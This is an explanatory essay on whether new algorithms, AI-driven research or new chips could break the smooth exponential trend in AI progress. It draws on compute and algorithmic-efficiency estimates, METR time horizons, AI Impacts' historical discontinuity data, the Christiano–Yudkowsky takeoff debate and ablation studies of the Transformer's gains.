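# How new algorithms, AI-driven research and new chips could break the trend in AI progress

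## What is the smooth trend, and what would count as a break in it?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large neural networks, called models. These are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which developers adjust by training the programs on text, images and other data. Since about 2019, several measures of these models' ability have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, multiplying by a similar factor each year, and many forecasts of advanced AI extend this trend into the future. A revolutionary algorithm, AI systems that speed up the search for better algorithms, or chips of a new design could break the trend, while shortages of money, energy or data could slow progress.

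Whether new algorithms, AI-driven research or new chips would count as a break in the trend depends on what would have happened without them, which is harder to estimate than it looks from a straight line on a chart.

### The inputs

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three inputs to AI progress: computing power (compute), algorithms and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a training method needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. For instance, GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests.

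The table lists the growth rates that Bengio and colleagues report alongside Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power on a chip about every two years. The doubling times are calculated from the reported growth rates.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, most compute-intensive models | about 5x | 5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3x (range 2x to 6x) | 8 months (range 5 to 12) |
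| Size of training datasets | about 2.5x | 9 months |
| Computing power per chip (Moore's law) | about 1.4x | 24 months |

Better chips evidently supply only part of the growth in compute. If chips improved at the pace of Moore's law, developers would have to get the remaining factor of about 3.5 each year by using more chips or running them for longer. This split is rough because AI chips have their own efficiency trends, but it explains why the trend depends so much on money. A frontier training run already costs roughly $500 million in compute, and Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

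Processing more text takes more arithmetic, so the 5x growth in compute already includes most of the growth in datasets. Multiplying the two growth rates would count that part twice.

### Effective compute

A better algorithm and a bigger computer can produce the same improvement, which makes it possible to express one in units of the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a simple equation for a model's capability *C*:

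*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much capability a proportional increase in compute adds, and *b* stands for the quality of the training method. If a new method raises *b* by Δ*b*, a developer using the old method would need exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times as much compute to match it. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain. If the new method does with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP what used to take 10<sup>25</sup>, the gain is 10.

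To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models that shared a training recipe but differed in compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and found an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This is twice the central figure in the table above, but it is very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1x to 50x depending on which LLaMA family supplies *k*, because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent and small errors in it change the result a lot.

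The equation also assumes that *k* is the same for every method. A scale-dependent innovation, one whose advantage over the old method grows with the compute used, would violate that assumption. Its compute-equivalent gain would be larger for a big model than for a small one. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this in detail.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 at a starting date. If physical compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. After two years, physical compute is 25 times its starting level, efficiency is 9 times, and effective compute is 225 times. Across the full 2x to 6x range for efficiency, effective compute could grow 10x to 30x a year.

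### Two measures of capability

Effective compute measures what goes into building AI models. Researchers usually measure what the models can do by their scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Within months or a few years, the best models score near 100%, and the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem, and much of the argument about trends in AI relies on them.

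The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a technique from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with capability *C* should score, on a benchmark of difficulty *D*,

1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

which is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. The slope α governs how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, show the difference. WeirdML has a shallow slope, and a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI about 13 points are enough.

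Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the scores alone, which works because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests. The original paper used 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Release dates and training compute play no part in the fit. When the index rises in a fairly straight line over time, the rise is therefore a finding and not something the method built in. (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs its own version, the AECI, mostly on internal benchmarks. According to an online reference entry titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.)

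The time horizon takes a different route and measures capability in hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The AI model then attempts the same tasks several times each. For each model METR fits a curve relating its probability of success, *p*, to task length, *t*:

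ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *c* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* equals one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*c*.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person; the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks rather than the odds on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, more like a freelancer than an experienced employee, and the tasks are tidier than most real work.

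Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, or growth of about 3.6x a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task set, and the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

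### A straight line on one scale, a curve on another

On a chart of the ECI, progress looks like a steady climb. On a chart of time horizons in hours, it looks like a wall. The two are nonetheless close to being the same data. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score, on the scale their paper used before Epoch AI chose the present units, predicts its time horizon fairly well through

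time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale, which the formula converts to a time horizon of a little under 4 minutes. GPT-5 scores 2.65, which converts to about 3 hours, close to METR's own figure. A gap of roughly one unit in score therefore multiplies the horizon by nearly 50. The best models' scores rose by a constant amount, about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. METR's own equation also puts a model's ability in an exponent, so a steady rise in ability makes the horizon grow exponentially.

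Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither picture is right, because AI capability, unlike temperature, has no natural unit. If hours were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. But the ECI's steps are equal only because its designers assumed that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis also points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they build tests could look like a change in the models.

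Plotting the time horizon on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal factors, does not fully solve the problem either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that it mostly does, but that between about 2 and 30 minutes it barely rises, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a five-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model whose horizon is in that range would look like a large jump.

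Lewis's objection seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the shape of a single capability curve. It applies less to comparisons over time on one fixed scale. Epoch AI says that changes in the ECI's slope are meaningful, although its absolute slope is not. This holds only if the benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. The objection doesn't apply to physical compute, because everyone can agree on what twice as many operations means.

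### Three kinds of break

If effective compute grows at a steady 15x a year, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. That line can break in three ways.

A **jump** is a one-off rise above the trend, after which growth continues at the old rate. For example, researchers might discover a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute. Every later model would benefit from it, but researchers would find the next method no faster than before.

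In a **change of rate**, the growth rate rises or falls and stays there, so the line has a kink with a straight stretch on either side. Anthropic's safety policy contains a working definition of a large acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as requiring that overall progress run, or be expected to run, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. As an example of a slowdown, if physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, progress on the logarithmic chart would fall to about 41% of its former pace.

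In **self-sustaining acceleration**, the trend line keeps getting steeper after the break because each gain speeds up the next. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes how this could happen in AI. More capable models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces even more capable models. For Davidson, the key question is whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even with compute held fixed. If it is too weak, AI assistance still makes progress faster, but the acceleration does not sustain itself.

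A real event can be both a jump and a change of rate. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of such cases from the history of technology, also found that the record then began to grow by 129 miles per hour each year, up from 16.

It is difficult to tell these kinds of change apart while they are happening. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which capability growth suddenly doubled. With realistic noise, the method detected the change within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of the runs without a change. The test also looks for one sharp kink, and Epoch AI concedes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

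### How many years a break is worth

A jump of "10x" says little until one knows how fast things were moving already. The useful measure is discontinuity size: the number of years that the old trend would have needed to cover the same ground. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, then after *y* years it has multiplied by *g<sup>y</sup>*. Setting this equal to the jump and solving for *y* gives

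years = ln(jump factor) / ln(annual growth factor)

Suppose a discovery suddenly cut the compute needed for training to a tenth, on top of the usual improvements. Effective compute grows 15x a year, so the discovery would equal about 0.85 years of growth (ln 10 / ln 15). Every later milestone would arrive about ten months earlier if the trend otherwise continued. The same discovery would equal about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress alone, which is 3x a year (ln 10 / ln 3).

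Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The effective-compute figure estimates how much sooner a given capability will arrive, because it accounts for the growth in compute that would have happened anyway. The 2.1 years measure how far the discovery outran the usual pace of algorithmic research. They would also be the right figure for arrival dates if compute stopped growing, because all further progress would then come from algorithms. The 2.1 years are uncertain because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. At 2x a year, the discovery is worth 3.3 years of algorithmic progress, and at 6x a year it is worth only 1.3.

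The formula applies only to jumps. With the other two kinds of break, the lead over the old trend keeps growing, as a made-up comparison shows. In all three rows, effective compute starts out growing 15x a year, which means it doubles about every three months. In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Years ahead of the old trend | after 1 year | after 2 years | after 2.5 years |
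|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 10x | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Change of rate: slope on the logarithmic chart doubles | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 0.2 | 1.7 | 6.6 |

After a year, the self-sustaining case is the least impressive of the three. If it continued unchanged, it would fit infinitely many doublings into about 2.6 years, so some physical or practical limit would have to stop it first. The 10% figure is arbitrary, and a smaller one would make the whole process slower. But the order in which the rows overtake each other is a reason not to judge a break by its first few months.

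Counting in years also partly escapes Lewis's objection, because the date on which a given trend line would have reached some level is the same whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. The result still depends on which line one extends, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Extending the growth of Royal Navy warships as an exponential puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of its time. AI Impacts also fitted the same warships with a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises over time, and on that curve the ship was 11 or 13 years early.

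The faster the trend, the larger a jump must be to count as a break in it. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "moderate" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. For effective compute, which grows 15x a year, that is a factor of nearly 600 billion, and even for algorithms alone it is about 59,000. An innovation in AI could therefore be the most important in decades and still fall far short of the threshold.

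## How often have other technologies advanced in jumps?

Some other technologies have made ten or more years' worth of progress in a single jump. AI Impacts collected examples to help estimate how likely such a jump is in AI.

### How AI Impacts counted

The researchers started with inventions that looked abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for more suggestions. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and gathered historical records of it. They had to decide what the past rate of progress had been at each point in a record, usually by extending a straight line or an exponential. If a flat trend had turned steep, they could treat it as two periods with separate rates.

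In AI Impacts' example of measuring a jump, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it stands at 800. At the old rate, that increase of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the quantity reached its new level 95 years early.

Across 21 case studies and 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years. They counted 20 of these as robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point. This subjective judgement ruled out the other 68. Fourteen of the robust jumps were also large, meaning 100 years or more. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can break several trends. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump.

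### Bombs, planes and missiles

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which range from an Egyptian pyramid to a superconductor discovered in 1987. One is the nuclear bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. By the formula in the previous section, that 2,250-fold gain equals roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate of a fourfold gain per thousand years. AI Impacts' own figure is about 7,000 years. Grace suggests several possible causes: the bomb used a newly discovered physical process, the Manhattan Project presumably spent far more than earlier explosives research, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

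The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner and some 350 years ahead of the trend. The jump was so large because planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean in one go. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could do about 30 miles per hour. If it had been able to keep that up across the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the liners.

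The intercontinental missile did the same in 1957, with a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate, and Grace thinks people could have predicted it. An unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far more than any plane of the time could reach. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have worked out that the record for crossing the Atlantic would jump once rockets could fly that far.

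The size of a jump can also depend on exactly what is measured. The telegraph cable of 1858 put the speed of sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for the other measures. The capability indexes in the previous section combine many tests, so they probably behave more like the other measures. Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the present era of AI by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead,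 though the contest had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

### A less selective sample

The 32% is not the chance that a typical technology will jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. (Some of the records were short, which works in the other direction, because those trends may have jumped at other times.)

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by starting from a list that wasn't made with jumps in mind, Wikipedia's history of technology. He read about 50 technologies from it, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the technologies (24%) had discontinuities he called big. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust discontinuities, leaving 4 in 50, which he rounded up to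 about 10%. The first big discontinuity came on average 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. From this he estimated a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that have a jump at all, and 0.1% for a technology picked at random.

Sempere acknowledged that these estimates are rough. He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them, and that Wikipedia's editors have their own biases. The average wait depends heavily on the starting point, rising from 88 years to 1,055 if one counts from the first mention of each technology. His guess of one third has some support, because AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight technologies that both projects covered, but eight is a tiny sample. The results also depend on what counts as one technology, since a broad field like robotics counts as having jumped if only one part of it did.

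AI Impacts also found an average of 0.1% a year for each trend. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the AI Impacts average comes from trends chosen for their jumps, some with centuries of sparse early data.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, at perhaps 2% a year if one happens at all, but said he had no principled way to make this adjustment. The estimate is hard to interpret because a large jump in effective compute would be a factor of about 10<sup>118</sup> or more. It can only make sense for some measure of AI that grows more slowly.

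### Do small jumps average out?

Overall progress could be smooth even if individual ideas arrive suddenly. The best-known dispute about this is between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky doesn't. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, their dispute follows a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that the AI revolution would be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

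A single new algorithm can bring a large jump. Sorting a million items takes on the order of 10<sup>12</sup> steps with a naive method and about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> with merge sort, a reduction by a factor of about 50,000. When a reader raised this kind of case as an objection, Christiano replied that such jumps are rare at the sizes people actually compute with. Researchers tend to find a decent algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that big jumps supply about 10% of progress, measured in logarithms, on problems that people care about. The history of sorting fits his account fairly well. John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, the same year that Konrad Zuse wrote down one of the slow methods, so the slow method never had decades to set a trend.

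Averaging makes broad measures even smoother. If a product's cost is split evenly among ten components and one becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 9%, because the components' costs add up. But a better training method can multiply the efficiency of the whole training run. A hundred improvements of 1.1% each would produce the 3x a year of recent algorithmic progress, and the curve would look smooth. If one of the hundred were a 10x improvement, the curve would jump. Averaging therefore keeps the trend smooth only if no single improvement is much bigger than the rest, and the history of ships and bridges can't show whether that is true of AI.

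Christiano also argues that large gains are easy in fields that have had little investment, whereas many people are already working on AI. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he attributes the rapid progress of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, to the very small investment in Go programs before it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an earlier debate, he says that such a jump happens when a large lab takes over from individual programmers, and that even then it amounts to only a few years of progress. General-purpose AI has little room for this kind of jump, because frontier training runs are already so expensive. Christiano also expects new approaches to start out worse than the old ones and overtake them later, which would change the slope of the trend without causing a jump.

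Yudkowsky and Christiano were able to test their views on EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to play Atari video games from much less practice than earlier programs. Yudkowsky at first thought it was a 10x to 100x improvement, which would have been strong evidence against Christiano's view. A rough outside estimate then put the gain at about 4x. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of 4x and 2x, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

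### When the product does the research

Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but he doesn't think a precursor that came close to the breakthrough must have had nearly as big an effect. His favourite example is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

For AI in particular, he argues that AI can work on improving AI, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each neutron releases *k* new ones on average. If *k* is 0.999, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or 1,000, neutrons before the reaction dies out. If *k* is about 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and after 10,000 generations there are about 22,000 neutrons for each one at the start.

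Almost no earlier technology has had a loop like this. Computers come closest, because engineers use them to design the next generation of chips. But in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky estimates that much faster computers would only cut the doubling time of Moore's law from 18 months to about 17, because computing power isn't what limits the engineers. If he is right, the smooth history of chips is weak evidence about a technology that replaces the engineers.

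This seems like a good reason to distrust the base rate, but the chain reaction supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it appears to.

At *k* = 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. The doubling is fast only because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. A generation of AI models takes months, so a loop just past the threshold would be hard to notice at first.

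Christiano expects the loop to close gradually. He argues that if an AI system could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month. He imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months, and again three months after that. In the previous section's terms, this is self-sustaining acceleration without a jump.

### The case for a jump near human-level AI

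In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviews eleven arguments for a jump in progress around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area. It finds none of them convincing but calls the question open. The table gives four of the arguments.

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' objection | What would strengthen the argument |
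|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the brains of human ancestors had huge effects | Evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at | Proof that individual humans far surpass apes at something evolution did select for |
| AI will improve AI | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | Quantitative models that predict very fast growth |
| Intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps |
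| Developers can copy a finished system at once | The copies replace software that is only slightly worse | Another large jump for the copying to amplify |

A fifth argument is that steady technical progress can cross a threshold where its value jumps, as the range of planes did in 1919. AI Impacts replies with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers get for their money would not. Nuclear weapons give this reply some support, because they don't clearly seem to have made explosive power cheaper.

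The objection to the feedback argument is the weakest of these objections. It relies on another base rate, drawn from feedback loops that mostly did not involve research, and researchers have since built the kind of quantitative model that AI Impacts asked for. AI Impacts also made its assessment when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the full count, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

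### Using the base rate in a forecast

The historical record is most useful as evidence against claims of very large jumps. Even in trends chosen for their jumps, only about 1.4% of new data points marked a large, robust jump. Someone who expects AI to make a century's worth of progress in one step needs a specific reason, such as a threshold that the usual measures don't show.

The collection has no good example of a technology that does its own research, so it is little help in judging whether AI research can speed itself up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side of the debate write down how much progress it expects from a given investment and which historical observations would prove it wrong. Measurements of AI research would then be more useful evidence than another list of inventions.

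The record is also little help with jumps of one to five years, because AI Impacts counted only those of ten years or more. AlexNet was too small to be counted, and so would be a secret project with 10,000 times as much compute as its rivals, which would be 5.7 years ahead at the present growth of 5x a year. Jumps of this size still matter, because five years is a very large error in a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

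A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until researchers found a new family of ceramics in 1986. With the jump of 1987, the rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds for AI, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that growth will return to the old rate.

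## Was past algorithmic progress smooth?

The first estimates of algorithmic progress in AI were consistent with many small, steady improvements. Later experiments suggest that a few changes produced most of the gains, and that the trend looked smooth because developers kept adding compute steadily.

### Halving every eight months

An early estimate for image recognition came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), who rebuilt popular networks to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. By 2019 the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7x a year.

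*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It compares 231 models by loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper extrapolates this to a total gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often date the same figure from 2012. No gain of even 10,000x appears directly in its data.

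Their method starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a training run:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is a floor that no model can get below. To represent better algorithms, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow with a model's publication date, *Y*:

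*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* exp(α′(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)) and *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* exp(β′(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>))

Because α′ and β′ are constants, these equations can only describe steady progress. Fitting them would still have given a yearly rate even if one discovery in 2017 had produced all of the decade's gains.

The researchers knew this and looked for a break in the trend. They tested for a single change in the rate of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 stood out, the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design used in almost all current language models. But the test had too little data to rule out smaller changes. They also tried equations in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and these fitted nearly as well as the steady version. When they excluded Transformers from the data, the estimate became so noisy that it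 was compatible with no progress.

So the eight-month figure is an average over a decade, and the data behind it could not show whether progress had been smooth.

### Taking a model apart

Experiments can measure individual improvements directly. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation.

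| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Normalization (keeping the signals in the network in a stable range) before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding, a way of telling the network the order of the words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a function that the network applies between its layers | 1.17x |
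| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | less than 1.05x |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. Based on the separate results, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by only 1.33. For the full change from the modern Transformer back to an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading type of language network before 2017, multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7x, but the measured effect was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for. If so, ablations exaggerate what each improvement contributed.

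They then added estimates from other papers for three improvements they couldn't easily test: better training data (3x), better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6x), and mixture-of-experts (2x), a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The total came to about 76x. The 22,000x estimate was 290 times larger.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

The ablations used tiny models, so the missing gains might exist only in large ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, they found that the rest, the reducible loss, fell with compute *C* as *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM and *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the modern Transformer.

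The difference between the exponents looks minor, but it means that the Transformer's advantage never stops growing. Suppose reducible loss is *p* *C*<sup>−a</sup> under the old method and *q* *C*<sup>−b</sup> under the new one. The two methods perform equally well when

*p* *C*<sub>old</sub><sup>−a</sup> = *q* *C*<sub>new</sub><sup>−b</sup>

Solving for *C*<sub>new</sub> shows that it is proportional to *C*<sub>old</sub><sup>a/b</sup>. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*<sub>old</sub>/*C*<sub>new</sub>, so it grows as

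*C*<sub>old</sub><sup>1 − a/b</sup>

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With the measured exponents, the power is 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Nobody trains giant LSTMs, so expressing the gain in terms of the Transformer's compute is often more useful. The gain then grows as *C*<sub>new</sub><sup>b/a − 1</sup>, where the exponent is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

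In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77x. A Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern Transformer, so most of the change in slope came with the switch from the LSTM rather than with those refinements.

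Other estimates of the Transformer's value at the time are lower but still large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at 20x to 50x, based on two comparisons. One uses compute figures from the paper that introduced the Transformer. The best earlier system for translating English into French had taken 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, and a Transformer at least as good took 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The statistical fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave only 7.2x, though with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Their equation for the Transformer did not let its exponents differ from those of older designs, so it could not properly capture a gain of this kind.

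### Rebuilding the total

A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 each for a tenfold increase in compute. They trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this, and the change is known as Chinchilla rebalancing.

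Kaplan's group derived its rule from small models, where following it did little harm. As compute increases, the rule creates a larger imbalance between model size and training data, and correcting it brings a larger benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains for a notable 2023 model, trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Because gains multiply, this table shows each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

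| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations that the study left out might explain the gap. For a model trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain would be about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

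This explains how a few discoveries could have produced a smooth curve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, a study like the one by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues would record tenfold algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm had stayed the same.

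The Transformer therefore caused a jump and also changed the rate of progress. Measured against an LSTM, a Transformer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by a gain that grows as the 0.39 power of that compute. On a logarithmic chart, effective compute would rise about 1.39 times as fast as physical compute for as long as the exponents held. On this view, the smooth algorithmic trend is partly growth in compute spending, counted a second time.

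### Growing at 63% a year, or not at all

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference can change the result. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year and only increases the compute, the models' compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. (With the exponents above, compute growth of about 3.5x a year would produce this.) Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2x every year, so algorithmic progress is 0%.

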